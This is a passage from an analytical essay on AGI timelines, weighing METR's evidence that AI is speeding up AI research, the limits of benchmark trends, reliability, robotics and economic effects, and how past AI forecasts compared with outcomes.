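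The most elaborate method, the filtered model, uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings for unknowns such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues left its existing settings unchanged but kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In the median remaining future, SAR arrives in February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2x in May 2026 moves the date later, because the remaining futures have slower growth.

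That February date is hard to rely on. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November. The few simulated futures that reached it came from one extreme of the model. In the median one of these, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training. Lifland and colleagues say that their model was wrong and that they haven't established why.

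Most of the methods behind the six dates use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, so the dates are not independent confirmations. If the true overall acceleration was 1.3x, which METR would not find surprising, AI's 80% share would be about 1.24x. Greenblatt had already expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A 1.24x speed-up would therefore have given little reason to change the forecast.

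All things considered, Lifland and colleagues now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before this update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The latest date in the table, mid-2028, is more than half a year before the ten-year mark. They published the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

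### How solid the acceleration is

All of this rests on about one year of faster progress at one company, and a single large jump can look like a faster trend in such a short period. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time leap and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos, which makes this much less likely.

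A smaller acceleration is still possible. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fit the data quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are only earlier or later versions of public ones, in which case the graph contains less independent evidence than it appears to.

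The jump may have come from a larger training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic had used more compute than its usual trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again when compute returns to that trend. The analysis lacked reliable figures for Anthropic's compute, but METR had them and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, so METR's conclusion should carry more weight.

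But companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of research, and labour accounts for only 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the growth in research compute is included. That growth can explain an acceleration only if it is faster than before, because steady growth was already part of the old pace. Neither METR's redacted assessment nor any other public data show how much of the growth was above the earlier rate.

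The longer-term question is whether the loop gets stronger or weaker with each step. Suppose the pace is now two "old years" per calendar year, where an old year is the amount of progress that used to take a year. If the pace stays there, the 2.2 years until the ten-year mark will bring about 4.4 old years of progress. If each old year of progress raises the pace by a further 20%, the total will be about 7. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that each old year lowers the pace by 10%, the total will be less than 4. If each old year raises the pace by 40%, infinitely many old years would fit into the next 21 months, so something would have to stop the acceleration before then.

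Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the most pessimistic case, but Anthropic redacted the details, and one year is less than half of the time left.

After that, the most likely bottleneck is compute for experiments. Kwa assumes it now triples every year, which alone speeds up research about 1.6-fold each year. If compute stopped growing, AI would have to multiply researchers' output by about 2.5 every year to compensate. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI raised researchers' output 3.5-fold, research would run about 5 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. The financial limits on chip purchases could therefore slow AI research even if AI takes over most of the researchers' work.

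## What the trends may not measure

By the ten-year mark, the best models could complete tasks that take a person a working year, score 31 points higher on the ECI, and still not be AGI. Both trends come from tasks that, as Lee points out, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much human work. The definitions of AGI allow few gaps in ability, since a system that gets one small but essential part of each job wrong would not meet the definition of TED-AI.

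The size of the gap is itself hard to measure. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that calling progress exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI has that property. Benchmark scores are related to general ability, but nobody knows exactly how, so steady progress on a benchmark could hide a slowdown or a speed-up in general ability. Sceptics who say that progress is "hitting the wall" need such a scale too.

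*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, argues that AGI is likely to look closer than it is because people only discover how large some problems are by solving parts of them. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, but chess programs succeeded with methods that had little to do with general intelligence. The essay therefore suggested that AGI was decades away. It also noted that the tasks AI was then mastering took people only a few minutes of thought, and that a new employee could take them on within five minutes of starting the job. Models now complete tasks that take people a day or more, but most benchmarks still use tasks that a newcomer could take on. METR's human testers, for example, are new to each task.

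### Work that is hard to score

METR's November 2026 update included tests that can't be scored automatically. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments that already have ratings. METR (2026) had used it in September as one of five tasks for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5. Philosophy has no answer key, but researchers can compare a model's judgment with these ratings.

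Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the fact that none of the designs were useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The improvement still looks substantial, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

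METR found a similar contrast in its earlier evaluations. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

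Training is part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can mark 8,000 sums almost instantly, but an expert who needed half an hour to judge each of 8,000 evaluation designs would take 4,000 hours, or two working years. An expert judging a choice of research direction might also have to wait months to find out whether it was a good one.

METR's philosophy test suggests that models are still worse than people at judging arguments, so having one model grade another's work may be an unreliable shortcut. Training a model against a poor judge rewards whatever that judge rates highly, whether or not the argument is good.

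One reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Debugging a program and running a research project both require noticing that an approach has failed. Some checkable tasks are also broad. A competitive game can require long-term planning, even though the training program only has to check who won. Developers probably had few expert-scored evaluation designs to train on, so the improvement in evaluation design is some evidence, though weak, that skills carry over. But Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics.

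This matters for the ten-year mark because AI companies plan to automate research before then. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eleven months before the ten-year mark. People would still supervise it, but it could work with much less direction than the intern only if it improved at the kind of judgment found lacking in METR's tests.

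### Reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The paper argues that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance because they measure the best it can do.

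The drop to 86% shows that the model misses different questions on different attempts. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each attempt would get about 86% of questions right five times in a row (0.97⁵), whereas one that always failed the same 3% would still get 97%.

Scattered mistakes are easier to fix, because a model can answer several times and take the majority answer. If every question had the same 3% chance of error, a vote of three would reduce errors to about 0.3%. But if the mistakes all fell on the 14% of questions where the model is inconsistent, it would fail those about a fifth of the time. A vote of three would then only reduce the overall error rate to about 1.6%, which is too high for a bookkeeper who posts hundreds of entries a day.

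The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly's team built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. But it does show that the main weakness is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text.

Poor perception also limits longer tasks. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that gap hasn't changed and horizons double every 4.3 months, AI would reach today's software horizon on these visual tasks between October 2028 and April 2029. Remote workers look at screens all day, so the gap could decide whether an otherwise good enough system meets TED-AI's test before the ten-year mark.

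Real jobs also include requests that nobody could carry out as written. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison of METR's trend with work inside OpenAI and Google. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80%, even on very short tasks. Impossible tasks might therefore explain some of the gap he found. But a good employee who couldn't do a task because a file was missing would notice and ask for it, so an agent that just fails isn't a full replacement.

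### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so what it picks up in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. People keep what they learn, so someone who joins a company in January is usually much more useful by June. This helps explain why METR's contractors were so much slower than the maintainers of its software.

AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that teaching models each skill in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. This makes him moderately pessimistic about the short term, though he is very optimistic about the long term.

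So far, developers have mostly worked around the problem by increasing how much text a model can read at once. At the earlier rate of 100 tokens per minute of human thought, a working year is 12 million tokens, so a year's experience would have to be cut to a twelfth of its length to fit in a model that can read a million.

Better memory also helps, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. But those games are much shorter than a year in a job. Notes also store facts better than skills, so reading a grandmaster's notes doesn't make someone a grandmaster. And notes work less well when many details depend on one another. Changing one price might affect a contract, a sales target and three pieces of software. An experienced employee may know this without looking anything up, while a model has to find the relevant notes and work out the connections again.

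A more direct solution is to keep adjusting the parameters as the model works. The main difficulty is that training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The training also needs a way to tell good work from bad, so, like reinforcement learning, it is hardest to use for work that is difficult to judge. And a company with private data would want its own version of the model, which would cost more than a shared one.

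Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that models could learn enough about AI research in advance to help find a better way of learning. The AI Futures Project expects roughly this order, with a SAR arriving before TED-AI. TED-AI's test also allows three months of preparation, which a system could spend training on records of each job, so it might pass without learning as people do.

Some sceptics define AGI more strictly, requiring it to learn from a single example whenever a person can. By that definition, none of the progress on METR's tasks shows that AGI is near.

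### Physical work

Of the main definitions of AGI, only the one in OpenAI's Charter might require robots. An AI that couldn't do physical work could satisfy both the LEAP definition and TED-AI. The threshold of 10% growth in the world economy doesn't explicitly require robots, but it would be hard to reach if AI couldn't build or transport anything.

General-purpose robotics is far behind software. One estimate puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 7.9 doublings. Counting from the model's release in September 2025, robots would get there in the summer of 2028 at the recent software rate, or in spring 2030 with a doubling every seven months. This is only an illustration, since coffee is one task and nobody has shown that robots improve as fast as software agents.

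Self-driving cars have a much longer record. *The AI Progress Paradox* used them as its main example of a problem that keeps growing. In 2007, cars did well in a contest that DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran on closed streets. Sixteen years later, companies were still meeting situations nobody had foreseen, and a driverless car from the company Cruise had entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

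Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The cars became safer than people at ordinary driving before they could drive everywhere people can. AI may likewise become better than people at routine office work before it can do all the work they do. Mistakes in an office are usually less dangerous, though, so companies can let AI attempt unusual cases sooner and have someone check the results.

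### Economic effects

If AI were close to replacing skilled workers, one might expect to see it in what companies produce. In programming, the evidence of this is modest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

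A simple explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up about 36% of the work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it. Another explanation is that much of the extra code has little value, as Anthropic suspects of its own eightfold increase.

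The effects are harder to see across the economy. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, even though the models had improved greatly.

Slow adoption explains some of this. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) finds that 16% of US employees use it daily. Companies can get more from AI when they insist that employees use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

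AI companies are a better place to separate the two explanations, because their staff already use AI heavily. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day. Even so, without help, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. Reluctance to use AI can't explain that, so the agents must lack some ability. But METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast suggests that today's AI can have a large effect where people use it fully.

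Slow adoption is also a less plausible explanation for a small economic effect from AGI than from a tool. A firm has to reorganise its work around a tool that does half of each job, but it could hire a system that does the whole job much as it hires a remote contractor. The small economic effect is therefore good evidence that the models of 2026 can't yet replace most skilled workers, but much weaker evidence about the models of 2029. In the software example, automating all the coding raises output by at most 56%, but automating the rest of the work as well removes that limit. Much of the economic effect could therefore arrive only when AI learns the last few parts of a job, and there might be little warning in the economic data.

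### Two sceptics from 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He thinks a model works from a huge collection of memorised templates, so it does well on problems that resemble one of them and badly on problems too complicated for any to fit. In his view, more training adds templates and makes the model look smarter, but it doesn't teach the model to stay on course through a long, unfamiliar project.

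Ruthenis thought people missed this because they supplied the judgment themselves. Someone who asks for ten ideas and picks the good one may give the model credit for the choice. Ruthenis expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s and AGI to come from a different approach, in perhaps 5 to 15 years. He was about 80% confident in his general picture.

Ruthenis's predictions about mathematics have been the least accurate. He expected that longer reasoning wouldn't lead to AI solving mathematics, and doubted that it would produce major breakthroughs even there. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems. It hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has gone much further than he expected. He had said that if AI did solve mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail too.

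He also wrote that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. That is wrong for mathematics, because anyone can check a proof, however the model found it, though people still choose many of the problems. He described software agents that broke down on complex code and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. METR's 27-hour horizon and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score no longer fit that description, though OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's hardest programming tasks.

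Ruthenis's prediction that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps is harder to judge. He was wrong about the model released as GPT-6, since GPT-6 Astra helped prove new results about prime numbers. But he had in mind models trained with roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and Claude Mythos probably used only about 50 times as much, so his claim that pre-training on that scale would disappoint remains untested.

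Ruthenis's claim about checkable answers has held up better. He said that reinforcement learning wouldn't meaningfully generalise beyond fields where answers are easy to check, and that having AI judge the answers would give only a limited improvement. METR's tests of evaluation design and philosophy fit this, though the progress from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests the limit isn't fixed.

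A post on the Effective Altruism Forum from spring 2025 makes a simpler prediction, that AGI will neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. That date is ten and a half months after the ten-year mark, so if the prediction is right, language models will miss the mark by at least that much. The post gives more than a dozen reasons. Some are about the people who make AI forecasts, but the ones about AI itself are easier to check.

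Several of these are now out of date. The author called progress slow and incremental, but the longest time horizon METR has measured has since grown from one hour to 27. In early 2025, leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles easy for people. Astra has since scored 62.7% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The post also called progress on self-driving cars dismal, but they now provide half a million rides a week. Robots in general still support the author's point.

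The post's economic argument has held up better. It said that AI had little clear effect on productivity, and McKinsey's figure, flat at 37%, fits that. The post also said that AGI would need deep scientific breakthroughs that could take decades. Nobody has shown that it doesn't need them, and faster progress on existing tasks can't settle the question.

In the discussion below the post, the author compared language-model benchmarks to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The rating rose very quickly between 2015 and 2017, but nobody took that as progress towards AGI, because it measured one narrow skill. The comparison is still a good warning about any single trend, including METR's. It fits the models themselves less well, because AlphaGo's skill didn't help it write a contract or debug a program, while one language model can now attempt both and also prove theorems. The improvement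 in evaluation design suggests that training on mathematics and code has helped a little with work that is harder to score, and the comparison would be much stronger if it hadn't helped at all.

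## How observers have judged the pace, and how their forecasts fared

On 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a user of the forum LessWrong asked how the model should change estimates of when AGI would arrive. People have asked much the same question after most major releases since, and still disagree about the answer.

### Reactions from GPT-2 to GPT-5

GPT-3 impressed some researchers in 2020 much more than others. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took it as strong evidence that larger models would keep improving, and criticised experts who played it down. Alex Irpan wrote in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) that GPT-3's results were qualitatively better than he had expected.

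Irpan works on robot learning and has dated his forecasts since 2015, so readers can see how he changed his mind. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, including physical work.

| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

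His 10% date moved 17 years earlier, while his median moved only five. In 2015 he had expected a shortage of labelled data to hold AI back, because ten times as many labels take ten times as much human work. But GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. He also thought he had underestimated how much researchers' own tools would improve.

By 2024 Irpan saw two main possibilities. AGI could come soon if scaling is enough, or it could take decades if new ideas are needed. Evidence for scaling therefore moved his early date for AGI much closer but did not change his late one.

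He had been wrong about some details. In 2020 he thought it would be very hard to make a next-word predictor act as if it had intentions, but modest post-training on instructions achieved much of this. He had also described how AGI might arrive quickly, with revenue from a popular app paying for larger models and research converging on the few methods that scale. He called this unlikely because so much had to go right, but four years later ChatGPT had set off most of it.

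When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many commentators concluded that progress had reached a plateau. They had some evidence, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had risen only from about 72% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 to 74.5% by mid-2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But METR's time horizon rose from about an hour to 2 hours 18 minutes between February and August, doubling every four and a half months, which was faster than the long-run trend.

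Professional forecasters also changed their estimates. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029. By August, his median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues.

### Why the same progress looks fast or slow

One cause is how often developers release models, because the same rate of improvement looks like a leap only when releases are far apart. The best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a developer that releases a model every two months would add 2.3 points each time, much less than the uncertainty in a typical score. If it waited 34 months, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it would add 40 points.

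Nearly saturated tests also make progress look slow. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025. That gain covered about 60% of the distance to 87%, the share of problems that at least one model run by Epoch AI had ever solved.

People who read low test scores on a linear scale underrate gains at the low end. Todd says he used to underrate the step from 2% to 4%, which is about as large as the step from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point gain, multiplies them by only 1.23.

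People who use AI for short, easy jobs have mostly stopped noticing improvements. The curve from the earlier time-horizon example, with the same steepness, gives a rough idea of why:

| 50% time horizon | Success on a 10-minute task | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (GPT-4) | 29% | 0.5% |
| 3 hours (GPT-5) | 94% | 17% |
| 27 hours (best public models) | 99% | 62% |

Someone who only asks for emails and recipes would have noticed improvement up to GPT-5 but hardly any since, while an engineer who hands over two-day projects would have seen most of the improvement come after it.

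Staff at AI companies use stronger models than the public does, sometimes months before release. If horizons double every 4.3 months, someone using a model four months before its release is almost one doubling ahead of the public. That could partly explain why insiders' and outsiders' views differ, though insiders also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

Most people judge a technology by what it changes around them, and AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, about 0.17% of the $60 trillion that the world pays for labour each year. If that revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as leading AI companies' revenue did in 2025, it would equal about 4% of the world's pay in two years. Revenue growing this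 fast would look negligible until shortly before it became very large, but the growth could also stop before then.

### Public opinion

In October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This is a judgment about how fast AI should develop, so it doesn't show that the public knows how fast it is developing.

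The public expects slower progress than experts do. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Many people who think AI is moving too fast may therefore also underestimate its pace.

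### Forecasts against outcomes

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
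|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
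| Largest AI company's revenue | "AI 2027": $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| A major unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. The corrections to FrontierMath explain part of the first miss, but not a 94% score more than three years before he expected one.

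The experts' time-horizon forecasts were too low because they matched the long-run growth rate instead of the faster recent one. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months, the long-run rate. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond that, which would take until early 2027 even at the old rate, well before the experts' forecast of 2030. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

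Almost all forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have done it 21 months after the survey. Later forecasts were closer but still much too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict such rapid progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

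"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress but came closer than most forecasts. It describes AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent, or far more capable than humans, by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how quickly each figure in the scenario had actually moved with how quickly they had predicted it would. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

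The result depends on how one averages. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. It also depends on the baseline, because the group drew the wrong curve in a published graph. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve.

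If the scenario's 33 months of events unfold at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, it would end between spring 2028 and March 2029, around the ten-year mark, instead of in December 2027. This is only a rescaling, and it assumes that events otherwise follow the scenario. The scenario was also the path its forecasters considered most likely, and their median dates were later. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

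### A survey with a fixed deadline

A fairer test is to ask many people for numerical forecasts for a fixed date and score every forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain in the median forecast, so a value above 1 means progress was faster than the median forecast.

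| Question | When asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
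| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks, but they were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. OpenAI also announced o3 while the survey was running, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and made it easier for late respondents to forecast 40%.

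Even these optimists underestimated revenue by almost half. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, and the starting figure they saw was out of date. Tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19 billion. The underestimate partly contradicts Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

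Accuracy on benchmarks was a poor guide to who would be right about AGI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI to take decades if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent predictions and checks them once their deadlines pass. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were:

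- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Some of these forecasts were much further off than others. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that his forecast would come true in three to six months. It took 18 months at Anthropic, a company especially keen to use AI, where Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Altman's forecast failed only if it required agents to be common. Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at an annual rate of $500 million by September 2025, but agents that order food or book travel had found few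 users.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, also expected a weak form of AGI too soon. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from 2023, reports that they expected it in January 2026, almost 17 years earlier than the October 2042 date they had given a year before. A 2026 snapshot of Metaculus gives September 2027. The January 2026 forecast was too early by at least several months, a much smaller error than if the forecasters had stayed with 2042.

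Investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether the latest predictions can be graded, says that two of the previous year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed. The last of this year's nine is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. It has already come true by some definitions, and by others nobody will agree on the result.

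### Do the questions favour the bulls?

Forecasters like questions with clear answers, and these are often about benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. A researcher writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money. The researcher found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A review that covered only benchmarks would have concluded that they were too cautious.

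Several of the misses also have the same cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problem all reward long chains of checkable reasoning, so someone who underestimated reasoning models would have been wrong about all three. This makes the record look more consistent than it is. Of the five formal forecasts Todd could score, his two clear misses were both on such tests.

Timing matters at least as much. A forecast that something will happen in 2054 can be proven wrong by 2026 only if the event happens early, while a forecast that AGI will exist by 2030 can't be proven wrong until 2030. An early review of long-range forecasts will therefore find that most of the failed ones were too slow. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias, because bold predictions with short deadlines come due first and usually fail by being too fast.

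The 2025 survey largely avoids this problem, since all its questions had the same near deadline and the answers could be wrong in either direction. Progress was slower than the median forecast on one of its five benchmarks, about as expected on two and clearly faster on two. The 2016 survey of AI researchers also did better than the 2024 one. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, from 2023, reviewed the 352 researchers' predictions for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

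People probably underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026. The evidence for this is strongest for mathematics, programming and revenue, and much weaker for the parts of AGI that have no popular benchmark.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Forecasters now give dates for AGI ranging from next year to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, covers two of the groups below: AI researchers who took part in a large 2023 survey, and leaders of frontier AI companies. As of early 2026, some of those leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

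| Group | What has to exist | Forecast | Chance by 14 February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Over 50% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | A system that meets LEAP's definition, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Under 20% |
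| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 | About two-thirds |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 | About a third |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | A little over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Not given |
| Some AI company leaders, early 2026 | Definitions vary | 2027 to 2030 | Not given |

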